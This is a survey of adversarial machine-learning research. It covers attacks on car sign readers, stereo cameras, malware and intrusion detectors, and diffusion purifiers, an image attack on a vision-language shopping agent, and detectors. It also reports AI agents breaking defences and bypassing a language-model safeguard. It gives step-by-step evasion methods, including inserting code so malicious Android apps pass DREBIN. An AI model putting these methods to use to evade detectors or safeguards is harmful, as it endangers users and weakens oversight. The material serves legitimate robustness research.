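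If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chance of hiding a sign at every moment is pⁿ, and the chance of faking one at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds against the car 35% of the time, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. Consecutive camera frames are not independent, so the real difference may be smaller. Wang and colleagues also recalculated older results with the memory included, and the success rates of some attacks, originally reported as roughly 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

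But remembering signs does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car that did not remember signs withstood all six attacks tried on it, while the car that failed did remember them. Differences between the cars' models and the substitute models may matter more. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the low success rate is weak evidence about attacks that create fake signs, which memory makes easier.

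Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one car model from each of four brands, so "at least" is too strong.

### Stripes and stereo depth

A research team at the University of Florida attacked the stereo cameras that some cars and robots use to measure distance, with a method that does not depend on copying a particular model. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and a near object shifts more between them than a far one. The distance is fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift in pixels.

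Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the distance B between the cameras is 12 centimetres. A car 12 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels between the two pictures. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other. It would then measure a shift of 15 pixels, which puts the car at 8 metres, or 5 pixels, which puts it at 24.

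*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a weakness found in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle made the perception system place part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern was enough if it was in the right place.

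The pictures themselves are ambiguous, which probably explains why the problem affects such different systems. An ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The university's announcement includes no success rates, and the team worked in simulation and at a controlled test site, so it is still unclear how likely a dangerous error is on a public road. The team was due to present the study at a security conference in November 2026.

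### Programs that have to run

A malware detector usually converts a program z into a list of features, x = φ(z), and classifies the list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of actual programs the problem space. They attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, web addresses, text strings and program components an app contains. It adds up the weights of the features present and labels the app malicious if the total is high enough.

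Anyone who knows the weights of DREBIN, an Android malware detector, can list features that it would accept. The list is useless unless a working app can have those features and still be malicious. With image networks, the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. For programs, the function φ that maps an app to its features has no gradient and no inverse, so the attacker has to change the code and see which features result.

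Adding one feature to a program also tends to add others, because the component that provides it depends on further code. If the original program has features x, the attacker wants the change δ, and the supporting code adds the change η, the new program has features x + δ + η. Suppose a component lowers the malware score by 0.4 but its supporting code raises the score by 0.5. The score then rises by 0.1, although the attack looked successful in feature space.

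Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that any attack on real objects must meet, and designed an Android attack to meet them all.

| Constraint | What it requires | How the Android attack meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can actually make the change | It only adds code |
| Preserved semantics | The program still does its job | The added code never runs |
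| Plausibility | The program looks real to an analyst | The added code comes from real, harmless apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Other software does not undo the change | Analysis tools cannot easily tell that the added code never runs |

Preserved semantics is a payload constraint, and plausibility is a stealth constraint. The attack must also be robust to preprocessing, which is easy to overlook. One earlier attack added unused permissions to an app, and a defender could remove its effect by ignoring any permission that the code never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues instead put the new code behind conditions that are always false but designed to be hard for a tool to recognize as false without running the program.

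Their attack runs as follows:

1. Take the 500 features that count most strongly towards "harmless", and collect five pieces of code containing each one from harmless apps.
2. Put each piece into a minimal test app to measure every feature it brings, and discard pieces that would raise the malware score overall.
3. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score, ignoring features that it already has.
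4. Insert the best pieces until DREBIN accepts the app.
5. Install the result on a simulated phone and check that it starts.

With these settings, the attack produced an accepted version of every malicious app tested from a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, taking a few minutes per app on average. It also defeated Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly to force attackers to change more features. Earlier malware studies had limited the number of changed features in place of a norm budget, but this limit proved less relevant because an attacker can keep adding code.

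The attackers knew everything about the detector. Checking that an app starts does not confirm that all of it works. DREBIN also classifies apps without running them. A detector that monitored the running app would record the original malicious behaviour, because the added code does nothing.

### Records and network traffic

Tables of data have rules of their own. If a loan application lists income, debt and the ratio between them, an attacker who changes one number has to change another to match. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as g(x) ≤ b. For a record x with a correct label y of 1 or −1, and a classifier that answers with the sign of f, they

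minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y · f(x + δ) < 0.

The method turns each condition into a penalty. It alternates between changing δ to lower the total penalty and raising the weight of any rule that δ still breaks. The main version looks for a single δ that works on a whole class of records. In tests on loan, medical, network and industrial-control data, an attack counted as successful only if the altered record obeyed every rule. The method succeeded between 2.9 and 47.9 percentage points more often than the best earlier method and ran at least 45 times faster. The rules can also be learned from the data when nobody has written them down.

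The altered features must obey the rules, but that is not enough for an attack. The method edits features directly, whereas an intruder sends packets and still has to find traffic that produces the right measurements. The intruder would also need the classifier's gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this makes gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, which do not reveal their parameters and are not built to answer outsiders' queries. According to the paper, real intruders are expected to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. The paper uses this to argue against resource-intensive defences, but the obstacles it lists are real.

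### What real attackers do

Researchers made the glasses, stickers, striped patterns and altered apps, and tested them on their own models or in controlled settings. In 2022, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched for attacks by anyone else in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They reported in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

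They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use. The 100 evasive phishing pages mentioned earlier come from this study. In slides about it, Apruzzese reports that the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone and that experts had to sort such samples by hand. The NIST taxonomy gives a lower figure of 4,600.

The makers of those pages needed only image-editing software and some idea of what a detector looks for. They also had to keep the pages convincing enough to fool users. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues therefore studied how users perceive pages designed to evade detectors.

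An attacker without gradients can still search for adversarial examples, as Square Attack does with images. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but describes how an attacker could try random changes instead.

The search of the incident database is weak evidence that nobody uses gradients. A public database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and the victim of a successful evasion may never learn of it. The search is also several years old. The 2026 paper on intrusion detectors states that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no evidence about attacks since 2022.

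## Filters that clean the input

An input filter alters or rejects inputs before they reach the model. Researchers call a filter that alters inputs a purifier. Operators like purifiers because adding one does not require retraining the model. A purifier can also work well against an attacker who did not expect it, because even mild processing may disturb the precise pattern of a perturbation.

### Compression, rounding and noise

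JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink a photograph, disturbs a perturbation by rounding:

1. Split the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Describe each block by 64 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly the block contains one pattern, from broad shading to fine checks.
3. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps.
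4. To display the picture, multiply the whole numbers by the step sizes and rebuild the blocks.

Suppose a coefficient is 37 and the step size is 16. The file stores 37/16 rounded to 2, and the displayed picture has a coefficient of 2 × 16 = 32. An attacker who raises the original coefficient to 39 doesn't change the displayed one, because 39/16 also rounds to 2. Raising it to 41 makes the file store 3, so the displayed coefficient is 48 and the attacker's change has grown from 4 to 16.

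In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a study of filters for software agents that read pictures, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this to predict when rounding removes an attacker's change. Rounding is sure to remove a change d when |d| < Q/2 − |r|, where Q is the step size and r is the rounding error of the clean coefficient. In the example, the limit is 8 − 5 = 3. They computed the share of coefficients that met this condition and compared it with the model's accuracy under JPEG. The correlation was only 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on shop pages, so rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect.

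Reducing the bit depth rounds the colour values. With three bits, each colour has 8 levels instead of 256, spaced about 36/255 apart. If the values are evenly spread, a shift of 8/255 has no effect on about 78% of them and moves the other 22% to the next level, a full 36/255 away. The average shift is still 8/255, so a linear score would rise by about as much as it did without the filter. Real pictures have flat areas where the whole shift may disappear, and deep networks are not linear, but the calculation is a reason to expect little from this filter.

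Adding noise to the input leaves the perturbation δ in place. On a linear score, the noise mostly cancels out while the effect of δ remains. Noise helps mainly when the attacker's input lies in a small region that the model misclassifies and the noise moves it out.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier also adds noise, but then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope that the perturbation will disappear too. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, one of the first purifiers of this kind. The method works as follows:

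1. Choose a noise level t between 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, and 1, which leaves only noise.
2. Add random noise to the input up to that level.
3. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise, usually over many small steps.
4. Classify the result.
5. If time allows, repeat with new noise and combine the answers.

Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and clean pictures, as collections, become more alike as the noise grows. But Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this does not guarantee that a purified picture still belongs to its original class. They illustrate the problem with data that cluster around two values, 1 and −1. A point that starts at 1 may cross zero when the purifier adds noise, and the denoiser then takes it to −1. This happens to about 2% of such points when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 31% when the standard deviation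 is 2.

Lee and Kim (2023) describe the same trade-off for images in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Too much noise removes the content, and too little leaves the attack in place. Lin and colleagues measured both effects on web-shop pages where an attacker who didn't know about the filter had altered one product photo by up to 64/255 per colour value.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages, in points | Accuracy on attacked pages |
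|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

At the highest level, the purifier damages so much content that accuracy falls on attacked pages too.

The noise alone does not erase the perturbation from a single picture. The earlier shift of 8/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 picture has an L2 norm of about 12.2. Even under very heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per value, the clean and attacked versions are about 24 standard deviations apart. Anyone who had both originals could tell which one the noise had been added to. The protection therefore depends on the denoiser, which replaces fine detail with whatever is typical of photographs. An attacker who knows the denoiser can search for changes that survive this step.

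### Attacking the filter and the model together

If g is the filter and f is the model, the system that the attacker faces is f(g(x)). A test that runs PGD on f alone and then submits the result through g measures only what happens to an attacker who did not know about the filter. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence and searches through both parts:

maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) over all δ within the budget.

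If the filter is random, the attacker maximises the average loss over many draws of the noise, as in expectation over transformation.

The search for an adversarial example needs the gradient of the filter g, but many filters have no useful gradient. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because tiny changes in the input rarely change its output. This causes gradient masking, which can be mistaken for robustness, as it was with defensive distillation.

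Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem as "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and broke eight defences in one paper. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) call masked and obfuscated gradients the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness, and count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Attackers get around a blocked gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real filter to get the model's output, but replace it with a smooth function that behaves similarly to compute the gradient. For JPEG, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which treats the filter's output as equal to its input. This is inexact but often good enough, because a compressed photograph closely resembles the original. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on software agents, PRAC, whose success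 rate fell from 93.3% to 21.6% when the defender added JPEG at quality 75. Optimising through JPEG raised it to 53.3%.

An attacker who does not know the exact filter can prepare for a range of filters. Lin and colleagues tested this on 126 photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255. Their first set of attacks included one designed to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. When the defender compressed at quality 20, outside that range, the model kept 66.9% accuracy. Adding an attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95 reduced this to 57.1%. At quality 50, close to the first set's range, the extra attack reduced accuracy by only 0.8 points. Much of JPEG's apparent strength at quality 20 therefore came from the attacker's wrong guess about the setting.

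Moving second is also an advantage when the roles are reversed. Some artists add perturbations to their pictures to stop other people from editing them with diffusion models. The artist has to choose the perturbation before publishing the picture, and anyone who wants to edit it can choose a filter afterwards. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such protections on 2,100 editing tasks. A purifier largely removed the protections without requiring knowledge of how they worked. It was built on a different kind of model from the one they targeted.

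### DiffPure under stronger tests

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks, computing gradients through the whole purifier. They reported that it withstood AutoAttack, BPDA and a spatial attack far better than earlier defences. They also acknowledged that purification took too long for real-time use and that the method could not defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

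Later researchers found that those attacks had been too weak. According to Lin and colleagues, Lee and Kim's 2023 re-evaluation found diffusion purifiers less robust than earlier papers had reported. Kang, Song and Li (2023) then built DiffAttack specifically for these purifiers. They blamed the failure of earlier attacks on unusable gradients, high memory use and randomness. Their method is different from the diffusion-based attack on classifiers described earlier, which is also called DiffAttack.

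The gradient becomes unusable because it has to pass back through every denoising step. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by a tenth, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows about 14,000-fold. The attacker also has to store the intermediate results of every step or recompute them. Because each run uses new noise, a direction that works for one run may fail in the next.

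BPDA with the identity function avoids the first two problems, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Using the identity function means assuming that a small change to the input causes the same small change to the output. A diffusion purifier is designed to break that link by discarding faint detail and generating new detail in its place. The approximate gradient therefore tends to point toward changes that the purifier will remove.

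Recent attackers use real gradients instead. Some run a purifier with far fewer denoising steps and use its gradient in place of the full purifier's. Others store only the picture between steps and recompute everything else, which saves memory but takes longer. They also average over several draws of the noise. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2025 that attributes most of the robustness of diffusion purifiers to their randomness. If that is right, any fair test needs this averaging.

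Purifiers have improved too. Nguyen and colleagues use more noise than earlier methods but correct the picture during denoising so that it stays close to the original. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255, which is 2.07 points above the previous best method in their comparison. Some adversarially trained models do better, although Nguyen and colleagues call their result a record for both purification and adversarial training. The 30 adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% with the same budget, and one that Scionis and colleagues tested reached 53.9%. The gain in speed is clearer, since their purifier takes 1.08 seconds per picture, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's method, which purifies each picture eight times.

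A more serious problem, which Wang and colleagues found, is that an attacker may not need to know which purifier the defender uses. They ran PGD through one fast diffusion purifier, averaging over its noise, and tested the results on eight other filters, including a blur, JPEG, DiffPure and several newer diffusion purifiers. With a budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Every filter was paired with the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely, so only the filter was secret. Attacks built through a weak filter transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers, so the shared classifier alone cannot explain the result. Keeping the filter secret, or switching between several at random, may therefore achieve little if the attacker can guess what kind of filter it is.

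### A shopping agent behind a filter

Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers that name the object in a photograph. Lin and colleagues instead tested filters in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent received a 960 × 540 pixel picture of a web-shop page, with a search box that named a product and five product cards below it. Each card had a photo, a number, a price and a rating, and the agent had to choose the right card.

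The attacker altered the photo on one wrong card so that the agent would choose it. Each colour value could change by up to 64/255, eight times the usual budget. People could see the change, but two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the unaltered ones. This attacker has a payload constraint, since shoppers must still recognise the product, but only a loose stealth constraint.

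Attackers who didn't know about the filter used only the undefended model to prepare eight perturbations for each page. Three of these were designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which images often undergo on the web. A defence's score for each page was its result against the most effective of the eight perturbations. Without a filter, at least one perturbation made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages.

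The aware attacker started from the unaware attacker's result and took 60 more gradient steps through the filter, using BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers. In the table, JPEG-60 is compression at quality 60, and the noise filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 16/255. The fixed-level purifier uses a noise level of 0.2 everywhere. DC-4, a fast version of the published purifier Divide-and-Conquer, uses a level of 0.4 where the model's attention is strongest and 0.2 elsewhere, and removes the noise in four steps. DC-4⁺ raises the lower level to 0.3.

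| Filter | Accuracy lost on clean pages, in points | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Fixed-level purifier | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG-60 and DC-4 lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, so the gap between them against the unaware attacker is a fair comparison. Stronger compression did not close that gap. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. The result also held on 273 new pages, where DC-4 kept 83.2% accuracy and the best simple filter with a similar loss on clean pages kept 44.0%.

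When attackers knew the filter, JPEG lost most of its protection and DC-4 lost about a third. The figures for these attackers are upper bounds. They are also uncertain because they come from only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for DC-4 runs from 45% to 70%.

Lin and colleagues checked whether the search had finished by running it for three times as many steps on 20 pages, then restarting with another attack. Accuracy with the fixed-level purifier fell by another 15 points, so the original search had stopped too early. With DC-4, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but the original attack had hardly worked on those pages. They do not report the same check for DC-4⁺, so its 80.8% deserves less confidence than its place in the table suggests.

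The test favours the attacker because the aware attack optimises the photo for the exact page the agent will receive, while a real seller may not know which rival products will appear beside theirs. It also favours the defender, because the unaware attackers prepared for compression and blur but not for a diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that preparing against any similar purifier might have lowered the 87.5% considerably, although they tested different models and a much smaller budget.

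The study also tested whether estimating an attack's location or strength helps a purifier. Removing DC-4's attention mask changed its accuracy against unaware attackers by 3.3 points, within the margin of error. Accuracy under attack was 56.7% with SSNI, a purifier that estimates a noise level for each input, and 75.0% with a fixed level that reduced accuracy on clean inputs by the same amount. SSNI's estimate hardly rose on photos with smooth, broad perturbations, probably because these resemble ordinary shading.

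### The damage from resizing

Most diffusion purifiers work on images of a fixed size, often 256 × 256 pixels, so designers shrink every input to fit. This does little harm to a photograph of one large object, but in an image of a web-shop page, it would reduce a product photo of 176 × 176 pixels to about 47 × 83 pixels.

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting the input into overlapping tiles, purifying each tile at full size and blending the results. They compared tiling with resizing on shop pages and on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

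| Task | Clean cost with tiles, in points | Clean cost with resizing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| TextVQA | 4.0 | 35.7 |

The TextVQA figure for tiles comes from a vote among the answers for 20 purified copies of each picture. Averaging the scores of four copies instead increased the loss in accuracy to 10.8 points. Each copy takes 1.41 seconds to purify, so the vote, which loses less accuracy, takes about 28 seconds per picture.

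Purifying only the important parts of the picture does not avoid the damage, because the attacker and the agent depend on the same parts. When Lin and colleagues confined an attack to the strokes of the letters, it succeeded on 64% of the photographs they tried, compared with 5% when it covered an equal area without text. Part of that gap came from extra search steps on the letters. On shop pages, purifying only the product photos with DC-4⁺ reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page.

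### What a denoiser can and cannot prove

A defender who wants to prove a model's robustness rather than measure it can combine a denoiser with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input. The denoiser cleans each copy before the classifier labels it.

The smoothing proof makes no assumption about what happens after the noise is added, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together as a single classifier. The denoiser is meant to raise the probability of the most common label, which increases the radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an ordinary classifier gives the most common label to 60% of the noisy copies and one other label to the rest. The proven L2 radius is about 0.13. If a denoiser raises the share to 90%, the radius grows to 0.64 without retraining the classifier.

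The standard proof requires the noise to be the same for every input, so it does not cover a purifier such as SSNI, which sets the amount of noise based on the picture. The proof also requires many more copies than purifiers normally use. At Nguyen and colleagues' speed of 1.08 seconds per copy, 1,000 copies would take 18 minutes and 100,000 would take 30 hours, although a one-step denoiser would be faster.

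Even then, the proof covers only small changes. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can guarantee an L2 radius of at most about 1.9. Moving every value in one of the shop's product photos by 64/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 76, which is about 40 times that radius.

No refinement of this method could remove the size limit, because the method relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two pictures, which shrinks towards zero as the pictures become more different. A proof that the label stays the same however much a picture is changed would hold only for a model that gives every picture the same label. A useful guarantee without a size limit would have to cover only the changes that preserve a picture's meaning, and nobody has a formula for that set.

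Purifiers have a related weakness in practice. They make an input look more like a typical photograph, which helps when the attack has made it untypical. A recoloured photograph, or a new picture generated by a diffusion model, may already look typical, so the purifier may barely change the features that fool the classifier. The limitation with colour that Nie and colleagues acknowledge is one example.

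### Automated tests of defences

A proper adaptive test takes expert work, which is one reason weak evaluations are common. Carlini, Rando and colleagues therefore tested whether AI agents could do this work. They gave agents the code for 51 published defence implementations and 24 simpler versions written as student exercises. A defence counted as broken if the agent's attack stayed within the usual norm budget and cut the model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean inputs.

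The agents worked through four stages, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on published code in the first version of the study, show where they got stuck:

| Stage | Published defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

When the agent could run a defence but not get a gradient, the cause was almost always a step with no simple differentiable version. The same obstacle makes human evaluations fail. In one case the agent made up a gradient by summing the pixel values. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library.

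Newer models did better in the published version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. In the first version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, a designer could test every new filter this way before publishing it. A successful attack would show that a claim of security was false, but a failed one would be little evidence that the filter was secure, since the agents also failed to break most insecure defences.

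These figures come from models released by mid-2025. Since then, *Claudini* (2026) has reported that agents given more than 30 existing attack methods devised new ones. The best of these bypassed a language-model safeguard up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods.

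## Filters that detect and reject the input

A detector leaves the input unchanged and decides whether the model should answer it. It computes a score s(x), which should be higher for attacks than for clean inputs, and rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold τ. The defender usually chooses τ using clean inputs. If 1% of them score above τ, the detector has a false alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it rejects. Lowering τ raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

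Detecting an altered picture seems easier than classifying it correctly, because the detector does not have to identify what the picture originally showed. However, the system needs a safe fallback when it rejects an input. A website can send the picture to a moderator, but a car that rejects its view of a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop.

### What detectors look for

Some detectors look for unusual statistics. Hendrycks and Gimpel described each picture as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training pictures. Attacked digits contained more of the patterns that barely appear in ordinary digits. Other defenders train a second network to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that passes measured image features to simple classifiers and needs no access to the model it protects.

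Feature squeezing, a method by Xu and colleagues, runs the model on both the input and a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colour levels or a slight blur, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives the input a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", but gives the simplified copy 25% and 75%. The differences add up to 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3, out of a maximum of 2. The total for an ordinary photograph would usually be much smaller, so the detector rejects this input. A purifier would instead accept the model's answer for the simplified copy.

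Feinman and colleagues ran the network many times on the same input, switching off different neurons at random each time, and rejected the input if the answers varied too much.

They also built a detector that measures distance from the training data. Let h(x) be the activity of the network's last hidden layer, which reflects what a picture shows better than the raw pixels do. For an input that the model labels t, the detector computes

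K(x) = average over training images z with label t of exp(−‖h(x) − h(z)‖²/σ²).

The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. A low K(x) means few training images with the same label resemble the input, so the detector rejects it.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used their own L2 attack to evade all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven recent papers.

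Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. One of them, by Metzen and colleagues, examines the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of adversarial pictures and also rejected 28% of clean ones.

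To attack a classifier and a detector together, they treated "adversarial" as an extra label. Let Z be the highest of the classifier's ordinary scores, and let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects the input. The extra label gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · Z.

An attacker can target a classifier and its detector together by treating "adversarial" as an extra label. Let Z be the classifier's highest score for an input x, and let D(x) be the detector's output, which is above zero when the detector rejects x and below zero when it accepts x. The extra label gets the score (1 + D(x))Z. If Z is positive, this score is higher than every ordinary score when the detector rejects the input, and lower than Z when it accepts the input. The attacker then runs the usual search on all the scores, including the extra one. If the chosen wrong label scores highest, the classifier has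 mislabeled the input and the detector has accepted it.

Grosse and colleagues trained a network with an extra label for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who did not know about the defense. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. The attacker did not need the network's parameters either, because attacks made using a substitute network, trained the same way on different images, worked 98% of the time.

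The detector that switches off random neurons was harder to evade. It caught 60% of the attempts in a first attack that used the extra label. Carlini and Wagner then searched for one perturbation that produced the wrong label in many copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were about five times as large as without the detector, but still too small to see.

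Two of the detectors relied on properties of a particular dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, so the pixels at the edge are almost always zero. Typical attacks change those pixels slightly, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's statistics detected that change. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the edge pixels alone, and on CIFAR-10, which has no such frame, the statistics showed no difference between clean and adversarial images.

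Feinman and colleagues' distance measure also worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked pictures scored as closer to the training data than their originals. This is probably because the detector compares an input with training images of the label the model gave it. An attack that pushes the hidden layer towards "cat" makes the picture score as a more typical cat.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. They also asked designers to report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, since a high detection rate is useless if the detector also rejects many ordinary inputs.

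### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. In its theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects.

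The theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share of photographs. This classifier never rejects. Given an input x′, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
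3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a photograph x with correct label y. The attacker submits some x′ within ε/2 of x.

If the detector accepts x′, it must give the label y, because x′ is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects x′, the search in step 2 always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input, z, but z is also within ε/2 of x′, so by the triangle inequality the distance from x to z is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector must therefore label z as y too, so the classifier returns the correct label in both cases.

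Engineers use the same reasoning in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as the codeword 000 and 1 as the codeword 111. A receiver who gets 010 knows that an error occurred, because 010 is not a codeword. One or two flipped digits cannot turn one codeword into the other, so the code detects up to two errors. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest codeword, which for 010 is 000. If two digits of 000 flip to give 110, the nearest codeword is 111 and the correction is wrong. In Tramèr's proof, clean photographs correspond to codewords, the perturbation to the transmission errors, and step 2 to the correction.

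The result also holds in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of another input that it labels differently. The detector may reject more clean pictures, since the classifier is not robust on all of them.

### What published detectors claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He estimated the robust accuracy each one claimed by subtracting its clean error rate, false alarm rate and share of missed attacks from 100%. The estimate is cautious because the same picture may count in more than one of these rates. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, it is 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%.

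He compared each estimate with the best classifier he knew of at half the budget. Six of the comparisons follow, for detectors by Raghuram, Miller, Lee, Roth, and Xu, each with colleagues, and by Hendrycks and Gimpel.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy at ε, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
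| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors, including all of these except Roth's, implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the 14.

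Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against attacks designed to evade it, but the attacks were probably too weak. On MNIST, they reported that it caught at least 95% of attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

The theorem does not prove any of these claims false, because a practical detector could exist without a practical classifier. Step 2 has to search a whole ball of inputs, which would take impossibly long for a deep network. People seem to manage the task, so it is also unsurprising that a robust classifier is possible in principle. Tramèr's suspicion also depends on his judgement that nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier much more robust without more training data. If someone found a way,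 an impressive detector would be less suspicious.

Results for provable defences closely match the theorem. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separate, practical detector with 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

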